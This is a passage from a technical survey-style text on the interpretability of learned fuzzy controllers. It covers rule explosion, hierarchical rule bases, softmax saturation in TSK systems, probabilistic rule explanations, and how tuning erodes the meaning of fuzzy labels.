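The selected inputs may also be hard to explain. In the ranking for the velocity setting, current fatigue came first and the plant's consumption 13 steps earlier came third. An engineer might ask why 13 steps, and the only answer may be that the number came from the data. Hein and colleagues describe the smaller FGPRL policy as substantially more interpretable, but they judged this from its size and did not test it with human readers.

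FGPRL did less well on the cart-pole swing-up. Its best policy at the size of two full rules had a penalty of 48.88 in the simulator, slightly worse than the swarm method's median. But some FGPRL policies outperformed the swarm's on the true dynamics, which made Hein and colleagues suspect that the swarm method was exploiting errors in the learned model. A compact policy's score in the simulator is weak evidence for an auditor until someone has run the policy on the real machine.

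Leaving inputs out can make a fault easy to spot. Hein and colleagues also built a real cart-pole from cheap parts and used a related program that evolves equations instead of fuzzy rules. It chose five of 50 available inputs:

force = 25 × (angle now) − (angle 9 steps ago) / (0.65 + angular speed 8 steps ago) + (cart position 7 steps ago) + (cart speed 1 step ago)

This controller balanced the pole, but the second term becomes very large when the angular speed 8 steps earlier was close to −0.65. A reader can find this problem with school algebra. A similar problem would be much harder to find in 16 rules with 17 conditions each.

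### Splitting the rule base into layers

Some tasks need all their inputs. In 1991, G. V. S. Raju, J. Zhou and R. A. Kisner proposed hierarchical fuzzy systems as a way to avoid rule explosion without dropping inputs. As Ojha and colleagues describe it, the designer splits a controller into small fuzzy systems and feeds the output of one into another.

The simplest layout is a chain. The first rule base combines two inputs into one number, the second combines that number with a third input, and so on until the last rule base produces the action. A chain for d inputs has d − 1 rule bases. If every input and every intermediate number has three fuzzy sets, each rule base has 9 rules and the whole chain has 9(d − 1).

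| Inputs | Rules in a full grid | Rules in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 27 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 63 |
| 17 | 129,140,163 | 144 |

Someone could read 144 rules in an afternoon. This saving depends on each intermediate number carrying all the information about the earlier inputs that the later rule bases need. Suppose the right action depends on x when z is small and on y when z is large. A chain that combines x and y first has to reduce them to one number before it uses z to determine which one matters, so some information is lost. Ojha and colleagues note that some functions can't be split up in this way.

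The same controller can be easy or hard to read, depending on what its intermediate numbers mean. For the linear equation that balances the pole, one small rule base could combine the pole's angle and angular speed into 6.98 × angle + 2 × angular speed. Dividing by 6.98 gives the angle plus 0.29 times the angular speed, which is roughly where the pole will be in 0.3 seconds if it keeps moving at the same rate. A second rule base could combine the cart's position and speed into a forecast of where the cart will be in about a second. A third would weigh the two forecasts against each other, and a reader could follow its rules because both inputs have a plain meaning.

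A chain that takes in the angle first, then the cart's position, then the two speeds can compute the same force with the same 27 rules. But its first intermediate number is a multiple of an angle plus a distance, and there is no word for that. A reader can't tell which states a condition like "IF the first intermediate value is medium" covers without working backwards through the first rule base.

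Layers also make corrections harder to contain, because they lack the one-step paths from input to action that Elkan valued in the early controllers. In a chain with 17 inputs, the first two inputs pass through 16 rule bases. Changing one rule in the first rule base can affect the action for every combination of the other 15 inputs, whereas in a full grid the change would stay local.

Ojha and colleagues mention one property that can help, monotonicity. If raising an input never lowers the output in any of the small rule bases, the same holds for the whole chain. An auditor could then be sure that a pole leaning further to the right never gets a weaker push to the right, without knowing what the intermediate numbers stand for. Monotonicity guarantees the direction of an effect but not its size, and it doesn't help with tasks where the right response isn't monotone.

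### Giving the intermediate variables a meaning

Magdalena (2019), in *Semantic interpretability in hierarchical fuzzy systems*, argues that having fewer rules makes a layered system more interpretable only if its intermediate variables mean something to the reader. Magdalena proposes building "semantically decouplable" hierarchies, which can be split into parts that make sense separately. A hierarchy whose intermediate variables are the two cart-pole forecasts would qualify, but one that used the sum of an angle and a distance would not.

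Some machines have control tasks that divide naturally into parts. Ojha and colleagues describe Hani Hagras's 2004 controller for a mobile robot, in which a top level coordinates separate navigation behaviours in the lower level. An auditor can examine each behaviour separately. The natural division is less obvious for HalfCheetah, whose joints all have to work together.

*Hierarchical decomposition of fuzzy controllers based on meta-knowledge* (Magdalena, Monasterio-Huelin and Rivero, 1998) describes a hierarchy without intermediate inputs, in which the output of one level changes the meaning of the terms that the next level uses. In a car, for example, the upper level might detect a wet road and shift the fuzzy set for "fast" towards lower speeds. The lower rules keep their familiar vocabulary, but they can still be difficult to interpret because the reader has to know what "fast" means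 at the moment.

In *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2020) tested whether people find layered systems easier to understand. They asked 25 people at a fuzzy systems conference in Naples to rank three designs for telling iris species apart. The inputs were the length and width of a flower's petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts beneath the petals). The first design was a flat list of rules, the second was a chain, and the third was a tree with one rule base for the sepals, one for the petals, and one that combined the results. Each participant ranked the designs twice, once with two labels per input and once with three.

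| Design | Rules, two labels | Ranked first | Rules, three labels | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 16 | 20% | 81 | 20% |
| Tree | 12 | 76% | 27 | 72% |
| Chain | 12 | 8% | 27 | 16% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because participants could give equal ranks. The tree won easily, although it had the same number of rules as the chain. Several participants said that dealing with petals and sepals separately was more intuitive, as we would expect from Magdalena's argument. The chain also has one more layer than the tree, so the experiment can't show that meaning alone made the difference. But with three labels, the chain had a third as many rules as the flat list, and its average rank was only slightly better (2.2 against 2.4, where 1 is best).

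Razak and colleagues then asked 40 people online to compare the interpretability of pairs of designs for controlling a rotary crane with six inputs. The results were messier. Between a flat design and one split into two parts, 21 people found the flat one more interpretable, 11 chose the split one and 8 saw no difference. The flat design also beat another two-part design by 20 to 12. Splitting further helped only sometimes. One three-part design beat a two-part design by 25 to 13, but a different three-part design beat a four-part one by 25 to 11.

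The same study casts doubt on formulas meant to measure readability. A standard index, based mainly on the numbers of rules, conditions and labels, gave the flat crane design the lowest score of all twelve designs, even though more people preferred it than the alternative in both of its comparisons. Razak and colleagues extended the index to layered systems in several ways. The best version matched the answers of an average of 17 of the 40 participants per pair. Picking at random among "the first", "the second" and "equal" would match about 13.

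Both experiments recorded participants' preferences without asking them to predict an output or find a fault. The participants in Naples were fuzzy systems researchers, some recruited at a session on interpretability. The results still count against the idea that cutting the number of rules is enough to make a rule base readable. Razak, Garibaldi and Wagner (2024), in *A Comprehensive Guideline to Design Interpretable Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, likewise treat readability as something the designer has to plan for.

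That planning is easy to lose when software designs the hierarchy. Ojha and colleagues describe a program that uses genetic programming to choose the inputs to each small rule base and how the rule bases connect. If the search rewards only performance, nothing in it favors a forecast of the pole's position over a sum of an angle and a distance.

In a genetic fuzzy tree, an engineer typically lays out the small fuzzy systems and a genetic algorithm tunes them all together. The best-known example is ALPHA, which Nicholas Ernest and colleagues built to fly simulated fighter aircraft. Their 2016 paper on ALPHA lists the possibility of formal verification among the approach's strengths and quotes high praise from Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel who flew against ALPHA in a simulator. Neither is evidence that a pilot or a safety officer could read ALPHA's rules, because Lee was praising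 how it fought and a machine can check a tree that no person understands.

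## How many rules decide a single action

A longer rule base gives an auditor more to read, but tracing a single action involves only the rules that fired when it was taken. If three rules out of 5,000 fired, someone investigating a bad action can ignore the rest. The number that fire depends on how much the fuzzy sets overlap, and engineers have good reason to want overlap.

The pole controller's force can pass gradually from +10 to −10 only because its fuzzy sets overlap, so opposing rules fire together in between. If the labels had sharp borders, every angle to the right of upright would be fully "positive" and every angle to the left fully "negative", and likewise for the speed. Exactly one rule would fire in each state, which would make tracing trivial. But the force would jump from +10 when the pole leaned and swung very slightly to the right to −10 when it leaned and swung very slightly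 to the left, and the cart would rattle back and forth around the balance point.

The same is true of any controller with constant consequents. If only one rule fires at a time, the action stays constant inside each rule's region and jumps at the border. Linear consequents can avoid the jump if neighbouring formulas agree all along the border, but learning is unlikely to produce that agreement unless the designer builds it in. Smooth control therefore normally means that several rules jointly determine an action.

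### The count doubles with every input

*Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic, 2008) uses a layout of fuzzy sets meant to keep the labels readable. The membership degrees add up to 1 at every value of an input, and each set reaches 1 somewhere. If the membership degree in each set only rises and then falls, any value belongs to at most two sets. The pole's labels follow this pattern.

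In a grid, either of the two sets for one input can combine with either of the two sets for the next, so up to 2^d rules fire at once with d inputs.

| Inputs | Most rules that can fire at once | Weight of the strongest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64% |
| 4 | 16 | 41% |
| 8 | 256 | 17% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 2.3% |

The last column assumes a fairly clear-cut state, in which every input belongs to one label to degree 0.8 and to the neighbouring label to degree 0.2. It also assumes that AND multiplies these degrees, so with d inputs the strongest rule has a weight of 0.8^d. With 17 inputs, roughly the 700 strongest rules together hold half of the weight. For one rule to hold half by itself, every input would have to belong to its label to a degree of about 0.96.

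Finer labels add rules to the rule base but don't change these counts, because each value still belongs to at most two sets. For HalfCheetah with three labels per input, the 131,072 rules in the trace are about 0.1% of the full grid, but reading them at one rule per second would take a day and a half.

Correcting an action gets harder too. If an engineer raises the strongest rule's consequent by 10, the action in this state changes by only 0.23, so a substantial correction means changing hundreds of rules, each of which also affects other states. Some rules may also have large, opposite consequents that nearly cancel, so an engineer may learn little about the final action even from a rule with a big contribution.

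These are upper limits, because a rule base with blank cells has fewer rules to fire, and an input exactly at the peak of a set belongs only to that set.

A designer can avoid the doubling by adding up the outputs of separate rule bases instead of combining every label with every other. If the action is a sum of 17 terms, each from a rule base with one input, at most two rules fire per term, or 34 in all. *FAME* (2025) describes systems that combine fuzzy rules with generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. In its experiments, such systems could capture the relationship between inputs and outputs with fewer active rules. But in a plain sum of one-input terms, one input can't change the effect of another.

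### One rule wins by a narrow margin

A policy with 16 clustered rules can fire at most 16 of them, however many inputs it has. If the rules' sets are Gaussian, all 16 technically fire in every state, so an auditor needs to know how the weight divides among them. *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks* (Cui, Wu and Xu) shows that the weight divides more unevenly as the number of inputs grows.

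The reason lies in the multiplication. For an input x, the degree of membership in a Gaussian set with centre m and width σ is exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²), where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Multiplying such degrees adds up their exponents, so a rule's firing strength is

firing strength = exp(Z), where Z = −(sum over all inputs of (x − m)² / 2σ²)

The score Z is 0 when the state is exactly at the rule's centre and becomes more negative as the state moves away. Normalising gives rule r the weight

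weight of rule r = exp(Z of rule r) / (sum of exp(Z) over all rules)

This formula is the softmax function, which neural networks often use to turn scores into weights that sum to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A rule whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and one whose score is 10 higher gets about 22,000 times as much.

Cui and colleagues give an example with three rules. Scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 produce weights of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so all three rules matter. Multiplying the scores by 100, to −10, −50 and −30, gives the first rule practically all the weight and leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the second and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the third. The order of the rules and the ratios between their scores stay the same.

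Scores grow in magnitude with more inputs because each input adds a term that is zero or negative. If a state is one width away from a rule's centre on every input, each condition holds to degree 0.61, which most people would accept as a reasonable match, but the rule's firing strength is 0.37 with two inputs and only 0.0002 with 17. If a second rule's centre is 10% further away on every input, the nearer rule gets 55% of the weight with two inputs, 86% with 17 and 99.997% with 100.

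Narrow margins like this are common in high dimensions, because the distances between data points become very similar. A slight difference in distance is then enough for the softmax to give one rule almost all the weight, which Cui and colleagues call saturation.

The researchers counted how many rules fired on random data with between 5 and 2,000 inputs, treating a rule as fired if its normalised strength was above 0.0001. With starting widths of about 1, the number of fired rules fell quickly as inputs increased. That number also had a ceiling for a given number of inputs, so adding rules did not always make more of them fire. Every rule could still be useful if different states fired different rules. But when the researchers trained 60 rules on a set of Amazon book reviews with 400 inputs, a few rules had a large average weight and most barely contributed.

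Saturation lets the auditor trace an action to one rule, but that rule may describe the state badly. In the example with scores of −10, −50 and −30, the first rule's firing strength before normalising is about 0.00005, so its antecedent is almost entirely false. It still gets all the weight because the other two rules fit even worse. Explaining the action as "the controller did this because the height was near this value and the tilt was near that value" would be misleading.

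Saturation also brings back the sharp borders that overlap was meant to remove. Almost all the weight can switch at once when a state moves from slightly nearer one centre to slightly nearer another. Someone reading the 60 rules on book reviews would also have spent most of their time on rules that hardly ever affect a result.

### Averaging makes every rule contribute

Cui and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing the sum in the score with an average, a method they called HTSK, for high-dimensional TSK. In a system with 100 inputs, scores of −10, −50 and −30 become −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3, and the weights return to 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. With 200 rules, all 200 fired for each high-dimensional input.

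They also tested an earlier method, LogTSK, which makes a rule's weight proportional to 1 divided by the size of its score. Multiplying every score by 100 therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and the three rules get about 65%, 13% and 22% in both versions of the example. In the test with 200 rules, somewhat fewer than 200 fired.

On fourteen classification datasets, with 30 rules each, HTSK had an average accuracy of 87.8%, against 84.7% for the ordinary system with widths of about 1. LogTSK reached 87.5%, and compressing the inputs first did worst, at 82.2%. Saturation also made training less stable, because the adjustments to the centres and widths became larger and more erratic. The arithmetic of the weights also applies to controllers, but the gains in accuracy may not, because none of the datasets involved a controller, whose early mistakes change the states it reaches later.

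Averaging makes the rules harder to interpret, which accuracy figures don't show. It is equivalent to making every fuzzy set √d times as wide, where d is the number of inputs. With 17 inputs, the sets become about 4.1 times as wide, so nearly every condition is mostly true nearly all the time. For example, the condition "the tilt is near this value" still holds to degree 0.77 when the tilt is three of the original widths away.

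The trace also gets longer. Suppose a controller for HalfCheetah has 16 rules whose averaged scores in some state lie between −0.3 and −0.7. The best-fitting rule then has at most 1.5 times the weight of the worst, and each rule has between 4% and 9% of the total weight. A complete account of one action would list all 272 conditions in the rule base. An auditor has to choose between that full list and a shorter trace that selects rules by a narrow margin in weight.

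A designer could try to set intermediate widths so that two or three rules usually decide an action together, which would keep the control fairly smooth and the trace fairly short. But the right width depends on the number of inputs and the data. In the tests on a dataset with 10 inputs, starting widths of about 1 or 5 gave about 88% accuracy, and starting widths of about 10 gave 55%. Cui and colleagues chose their settings for accuracy. An auditor would want the designer to consider the length of the trace too. Researchers who extract rules from neural networks have proposed an activation-density measure, FRAD, that could be used for this.

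### Sets with hard edges leave gaps

Triangular fuzzy sets, and others that reach zero, keep rules far from the current state out of the trace entirely. In high dimensions, they often exclude the rule that should apply as well.

The following figures are calculated for an idealised cluster, not taken from a published experiment. Suppose each of a rule's fuzzy sets covers 1.5 standard deviations on either side of its centre, and the inputs of the states in its cluster are independent and normally distributed. Each input then falls inside its set 86.6% of the time. The rule fires only if all d inputs do, so it fires for 0.866^d of the states in its own cluster.

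| Inputs | Share of its own cluster in which a rule fires |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 8 | 32% |
| 17 | 9% |

With 17 inputs, the rule fails to cover more than nine in ten of the states it was made for. Rules from neighbouring clusters may cover some of them, and the gaps would be smaller for inputs that tend to move together, as a robot's joints do, than for independent ones. Widening the sets to about 2.7 standard deviations each way would cover 90% of the cluster, but they would then overlap much more with the sets of other rules.

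If no rule fires, the controller has to divide zero by zero, so the programmer must supply a default action. For an auditor, this is an advantage over Gaussian sets because the program can detect that no rule applies, record the event and switch to a backup controller.

Gaussian rules can support a similar alarm if the program keeps the firing strengths from before normalisation. Destercke and colleagues count a state as covered only if some rule fires above a chosen threshold. In an illustration with two inputs, the rules covered 99% of the data when any firing counted, but only 66% with a threshold of 0.1, so a third of the data had activated rules only weakly. They warn that Gaussian sets always give perfect coverage at a threshold of zero, but that coverage can drop sharply as soon as someone raises the threshold.

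A threshold of 0.1 does not suit every controller, though. If a controller has 17 inputs and multiplies the degrees to which a rule's conditions hold, a state one width from the rule's centre on every input gives the rule a firing strength of 0.0002. That state would set off the alarm even though every condition holds to degree 0.61.

### Multiplication or the minimum

Taking the smallest degree instead of the product would keep that rule's firing strength at 0.61 for any number of inputs. Destercke and colleagues also note that multiplication makes firing strengths shrink as inputs are added, while the minimum makes them depend much less on the number of inputs. Using the minimum makes a fixed threshold easier to interpret. It also lets the auditor explain each rule's strength in the trace by pointing to the condition that fits worst.

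The minimum ignores every condition except the worst-fitting one, which is why Kosko (2018) objects to it in *Additive Fuzzy Systems*. If one condition holds to degree 0.4, the rule fires at 0.4 whether the other 16 hold to degree 0.5 or 1. Changing those other inputs has no effect on the rule until one of them becomes the worst fit, where the response has a corner. One noisy sensor can also set the strength of a rule whose other conditions all fit well.

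In a large grid, the minimum also makes tracing harder. In the earlier state, where each of 17 inputs has degrees of 0.8 and 0.2, the best-fitting rule fires at 0.8 under the minimum, and each of the other 131,071 rules fires at 0.2, however many inputs it fits badly. After normalising, the best rule has only 0.003% of the weight in the action, compared with 2.3% under multiplication, even though its raw strength is much higher.

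With bounded sets, choosing the product or the minimum makes no difference to the gaps, because both are zero whenever one condition has a degree of zero.

### What "THEN" means when several rules fire

Even a short trace can sound odd when worded as an explanation. In the worked example, the strongest rule has an output of 10, but the push to be explained is 3.

Mendel and Bonissone (2021) argue in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* that IF-THEN rules are not a valid explanation of a fuzzy system's output. They propose selecting a small subset of the rules and presenting only the antecedents, as conditions associated with the output, much as a doctor might describe a rash as symptomatic of measles. For the pole, the explanation would be that leaning and swinging to the right is symptomatic of a push of 3, with no mention of the +10.

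The logic of fuzzy rules supports the complaint. Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi's *Explain the world* distinguishes two ways of reading THEN. On the implicative reading, the consequent must hold if the antecedent does. On the conjunctive reading, the rule only records that certain inputs go together with certain outputs. Most methods that learn fuzzy rules from data use the conjunctive reading.

In the pole example, four rules fire together, with forces of −10, 0, 0 and +10. The rules can all hold at once because they are associations, and the controller takes the weighted average of their forces, which is 3. If they were logical implications, they would contradict each other to some degree, and 3 could not be deduced from them.

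Kosko defines a rule as a patch in the combined space of inputs and outputs and points out that the formula for the patch is symmetric. The same rule base can therefore run backwards, from an action to a typical state in which the controller would take it. For example, a stored rule that pairs a pole leaning right with a push to the right doesn't record that the lean prompts the push, rather than the push causing the lean.

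Zhang and colleagues also warn that a rule learned from data may reflect only a correlation, although people expect rules to describe causes and effects. This objection is strongest for rules meant to describe the outside world. A controller's program computes each action from the rules, so the rules do cause the action, and an auditor can trust them as an account of the machine's behaviour. But a rule's wording is no evidence that the action is a sensible response to the state.

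Mendel and Bonissone's conclusion seems right for most states of an overlapping controller, but not all. When the pole leans and swings far enough in the same direction, only one rule fires, and the push equals that rule's consequent. In other states, a list of all the rules with their weights and consequents explains the push correctly, but it may be too long to be useful. The symptomatic version is much shorter, but it omits information an overseer needs. Someone told that a leaning pole goes with a push of 3 can't work out the push for a pole that leans twice as far, or which number to change if 3 is too weak.

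### A probability for each rule

Kosko is more optimistic and holds that probability theory can make a fuzzy system interpretable, by giving for each output the probability that each rule was behind it. The proposal applies to additive fuzzy systems, in which each rule's consequent is a set that shrinks in proportion to the firing strength, and the controller adds up the shrunken sets and takes the centre of gravity. The result is mathematically a mixture of probability distributions, one per rule. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for reasoning from an observation back to its source, then gives

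probability of rule r = (weight of r × density of r's consequent at the output) / (sum of the same product over all rules)

The density measures how strongly a rule's consequent set, scaled to an area of 1, includes the actual output. Panda and Kosko applied the formula to an image classifier and displayed the seven most probable rules behind its classification of a picture of a frog. This kind of display would suit an auditor because it replaces thousands of contributions with a short ranked list.

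The pole controller is small enough to test the idea by hand. Suppose its consequents are the triangles from the Mamdani example, each falling to zero 10 units from its centre. The triangles have equal areas, so the additive version also produces a push of 3. At 3, "no push" has a membership degree of 0.7, "push right" has 0.3 and "push left" has 0. The table also shows what happens when the triangles are twice as wide.

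| Angle, speed | Force | Weight | Probability, narrow triangles | Probability, wide triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative, negative | −10 | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| negative, positive | 0 | 18% | 28% | 22% |
| positive, negative | 0 | 28% | 44% | 34% |
| positive, positive | +10 | 42% | 28% | 39% |

The push is 3 with both narrow and wide triangles, but the most probable rule differs. With narrow triangles, it is a rule whose output is no push, and the both-negative rule has a probability of zero even though deleting it would raise the push from 3 to about 4.8. With wide triangles, the both-positive rule is the most probable.

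The formula gives these results because it treats the output as if it came from one rule, chosen at random, and estimates which rule that probably was. The controller averages all the rules, so a rule that pulled the action to one side of its final value can have a large effect and still rank low. The plain weights and contributions are more reliable for finding which rules pushed the action in a given direction. The formula also needs consequents with a width, which a TSK controller with constant consequents lacks. The designer would have to invent a width, and the ranking could depend on that choice.

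A shortlist of rules can also omit most of the weight behind an action. In the grid with 17 inputs and degrees of 0.8 and 0.2, the seven strongest rules together hold less than 6% of the weight. Any display of the top rules ought to include their combined share of the weight.

Kosko makes a second proposal that looks more useful for auditing. The controller can report how much the firing rules disagree, using the variance

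disagreement = sum over all rules of weight × (consequent − output)²

This number is 45 in the worked example and 0 when only one rule fires. Any controller can compute it from the information it already uses to compute its action. According to Kosko, apparently no published fuzzy system did so before a ballistics application in 2005. Kosko also says that an engineer who fails to disclose the uncertainty could in principle be liable for negligence if foreseeable harm results.

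An auditor can conclude from a large variance that no single rule explains the action. Kosko goes further and interprets it as a sign that the system is essentially guessing between its rules, but the pole example suggests a milder reading. When the pole is upright and motionless, the variance is 50, higher than in the worked example, yet the controller is exactly right not to push.

Disagreement between the rules can be close to zero even when the state is far from every rule's centre, because a saturated softmax gives one rule nearly all the weight. An auditor would need the strongest rule's firing strength before normalisation to notice that the controller was outside the range of all its rules.

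## What tuning does to the meaning of the rules

A trace helps an auditor only if the words in the rules still describe the fuzzy sets behind them. Tuning adjusts the numbers in a rule base to improve performance, which can change what a rule does without changing its wording.

### How ANFIS learns

Many learned fuzzy controllers descend from ANFIS (the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which Jyh-Shing Roger Jang published in 1993. ANFIS arranges the calculations of a TSK system in five layers, like a neural network, from the membership degrees in the first layer to the output in the fifth. Each layer is a formula, so a program can calculate how a small change to any parameter would affect the output. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times.

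With constant consequents and Gaussian fuzzy sets, the adjustments after one training example are

change in a rule's consequent = step size × (target − output) × weight

change in a set's centre = the change above × (consequent − output) × (input − centre) / width²

If several rules share a set, their adjustments to its centre add up. A similar formula adjusts the width. None of these formulas includes the labels, so there is no penalty for a change that makes a label inaccurate.

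If the correct force is 5 in the state where the pole controller pushes with a force of 3, one tuning step with a step size of 0.5 raises each consequent by its rule's weight. The +10 becomes 10.42, the −10 becomes −9.88, and the two zeros become 0.18 and 0.28, so both "no push" rules now push the cart to the right.

Training could also keep the consequents and shift the two angle curves 4 degrees to the left. The push is then exactly 5, and the wording of all four rules is unchanged. But an upright pole now counts as "positive" to degree 0.7, and a pole leaning 4 degrees left counts equally as "positive" and "negative".

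In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right push, so the error has to be calculated from the rewards. Zander, van Oostendorp and Bede (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems*, use Q-learning, in which the program predicts the total future reward of each action and corrects the prediction as rewards arrive. This correction replaces "target − output", and the tuning still doesn't use the labels.

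### Labels that no longer fit

Tuning adjusts each set separately, so "medium" and "fast" can end up overlapping almost completely or in the wrong order. Checking that the centres are in order isn't enough. Suppose "slow" is a Gaussian centred on 40 miles per hour with a width of 5, and "medium" is centred on 55 with a width of 20. A car doing 20 is then "medium" to degree 0.22 and "slow" to degree 0.0003.

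Other sets end up with a shape or position that no word describes. The centre of "high" can drift beyond the sensor's range, so no reading is fully high. A set can also spread until membership is close to 1 everywhere, which makes its condition true of every state. Zander and colleagues plotted the Gaussians of a small system before and after it learned to approximate a function, and one had become a flat line. They saw this as a sign that the method copes well with surplus rules, and as an example of why it is useful to be able to plot the sets. Both points are fair, but being able to plot the sets only helps if someone looks at the plots.

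### Weights attached to rules

Some learning methods give each rule an adjustable rule weight in addition to its firing strength. Detlef Nauck and Rudolf Kruse criticised this practice in 1998, and Nauck's *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2000) recommends that learning algorithms modify the fuzzy sets directly instead.

Suppose, for example, that the pole controller's both-positive rule, "push with +10", gets a rule weight of 0.5. If the weight multiplies the consequent, the rule now means "push with +5", and the force in the worked example falls from 3 to 0.9. A weight of −1 would turn it into a rule for pushing left, though its wording would stay the same.

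If the weight multiplies the firing strength instead, the force in the worked example falls to about 1.1. But when the pole leans and swings so far to the right that only this rule fires, normalising cancels the weight and the force is still 10. So a reader who sees "weight 0.5" has to know where it enters the calculation.

Halving this rule's firing strength has the same effect as giving the rule its own version of "positive" that peaks at 0.5. That version is no better as a description of the angle, because no angle is fully positive under it and "positive" means something different in the other rules. If the sets are changed directly instead, the damage is at least visible in a plot of them.

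### Consequents that cancel

The most misleading rules can have good labels. Suppose two overlapping rules each have half of the weight in some state, and their consequents are +50 and −48. The action is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 48 = +1. Read alone, the first rule describes a hard push to the right and the second a hard push to the left, but their combined action barely moves the machine.

Any two consequents that add up to 2 give the same action in this state, so the error there can't distinguish +50 and −48 from +2 and 0. They behave very differently once the weights shift:

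| Weights of the two rules | Action with +50 and −48 | Action with +2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 10.8 | 1.2 |

The table also suggests that such pairs arise when two rules overlap heavily in the training data. If their weights vary only between 0.49 and 0.51 while the target actions vary between 0 and 2, the consequents have to be about 100 apart to follow the targets. Some of the variation in the targets may be noise. The policy then fits the training data well but becomes erratic as soon as the machine enters a state where one rule clearly dominates.

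Consequents that cancel each other out also weaken the guarantee that the action stays within their range, which is wide here, from −48 to +50.

A TSK system is a collection of simple models, one per rule. Yen, Wang and Gillespie (1998), in *A global-local learning algorithm for identifying Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy models*, trace the problem to learning methods, most of which minimise only the squared error of the models' combined output. Yen and Gillespie (1999), in *Fuzzy Modeling with Local and Global Objectives*, warn that individual rules can then be misleading. They combine this global error with a local one, which measures how well each rule on its own fits the data in its region. Casillas, Cordón and colleagues, in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*, describe the global error as making rules cooperate and the local error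 as making them compete.

One natural way to write the local error for a single state is to compare every consequent with the target and weight the squared differences. A little algebra splits it in two:

sum of weight × (target − consequent)² = (target − output)² + sum of weight × (consequent − output)²

The last term is the disagreement that Kosko wants controllers to report. If two rules have consequents of +50 and −48 and the target is 1, the global error is 0 and the local error is 2,401. If both consequents are +1, both errors are 0. So adding a local error to the training penalises disagreement between rules that fire together.

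The penalty can make control worse, because smooth control depends on some disagreement. Suppose the original pole controller's forces are the right ones, its states are spread evenly over the ranges of both inputs, and training minimises only the local error. Each consequent then becomes the average of the right forces in its rule's region, weighted by firing strength. The +10 shrinks to +3.3 and the −10 to −3.3. Each rule now summarises its region accurately, but the controller applies a third of the right force in every state. Less overlap between rules would reduce this conflict, and Casillas and colleagues cite a study that recommends it, but the changes from one rule to the next would be more abrupt.

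### Is interpretability a myth?

Hüllermeier goes further and calls the interpretability of data-driven fuzzy models a myth, arguing that fuzzy researchers assume rules are easier to understand than formulas, although understanding is hard to measure objectively. A single rule may be clear, but an accurate model needs many, and they interact. The learned fuzzy sets depend on a random sample of data, including outliers, so there is no reason to expect them to match any word, let alone one that different users understand in the same way.

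The designer also has to decide what to show people. Membership functions may overwhelm the reader with technical detail, and words alone are useful only if someone has already found words that fit.

These points reflect a change in the human's role. In early fuzzy control, an expert wrote a small number of rules that were close to what they had in mind. When the rules are learned, the human only reads them, and has to work out the meaning of numbers they didn't choose.

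Much of this is widely accepted in the field. In *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar describe 1990 to 2000 as a period when researchers pursued accuracy and ended up with extremely complicated rules. They agree that accuracy-driven algorithms often produce models no easier to understand than a neural network.

Hüllermeier's stronger claim is that current data-driven methods give results no more interpretable than any other type of model, and often less. That claim needs evidence from readers as much as the optimistic one does, and Hüllermeier offers none. The three rules that Fuzzy MoCoCo learned for mountain car are hard to reconcile with the claim, even if their labels are easy to misread. Hüllermeier also acknowledges a middle way, in which an expert writes the rules and an algorithm fits the numbers to data, as in the polyester-dyeing example. The expert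 still chooses the words, but tuning can change the fuzzy sets they refer to.

### Keeping the sets in order

The most direct reply is to restrict what the algorithm may do to the sets. José Valente de Oliveira proposed such semantic constraints in 1999, and Corrado Mencar and Anna Maria Fanelli surveyed them in 2008. Alonso and colleagues list the main ones:

- Every set reaches degree 1 somewhere, so the word has at least one clear example.
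- If two values belong to a set, any value between them belongs at least as much as the weaker of the two.
- Neighbouring sets are distinct enough to deserve different words.
- Every value belongs to some set to a reasonable degree, usually at least 0.5.
- The sets keep the order of their labels, from low through medium to high.
- An input has at most nine sets, and preferably three to five.
- Values with a special meaning, such as the freezing point of water, sit at the peak of a set.

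These constraints would prevent the merged and misordered sets described above. They wouldn't stop the pole controller's angle curves from moving 4 degrees to the left, because the moved curves still have a good shape, a sensible overlap and the right order. A designer could prevent that shift with the last constraint, by adding a third label, "upright", and fixing its peak at 0 degrees. None of the constraints applies to rule weights or consequents, so values such as +50 and −48 can still occur when the labels satisfy every constraint.

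*Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) keeps the fuzzy sets fixed during training. Its systems predict how much water passes through a desalination membrane from three inputs, each with "low", "medium" and "high" sets spaced evenly over its range, which gives 27 possible rules. The program drops any rule with less than 1% of the total firing strength, then fits only the consequents, with a penalty on the squares of their coefficients. The penalty discourages cancelling pairs. For example, 50 − 48 and 1 + 1 both equal 2, but the squares of the coefficients add up to 4,804 in the first case and 2 in the second. The resulting systems were about as accurate as those built by clustering, and had fewer parameters and more distinct sets.

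Keeping the sets distinct left the values between them poorly covered, though. Khaled and colleagues set the width of each Gaussian to a quarter of the distance between centres, so a value halfway between "low" and "medium" belongs to each only to degree 0.14, far below the usual 0.5. Alonso and colleagues warn that distinctness and coverage conflict in this way.

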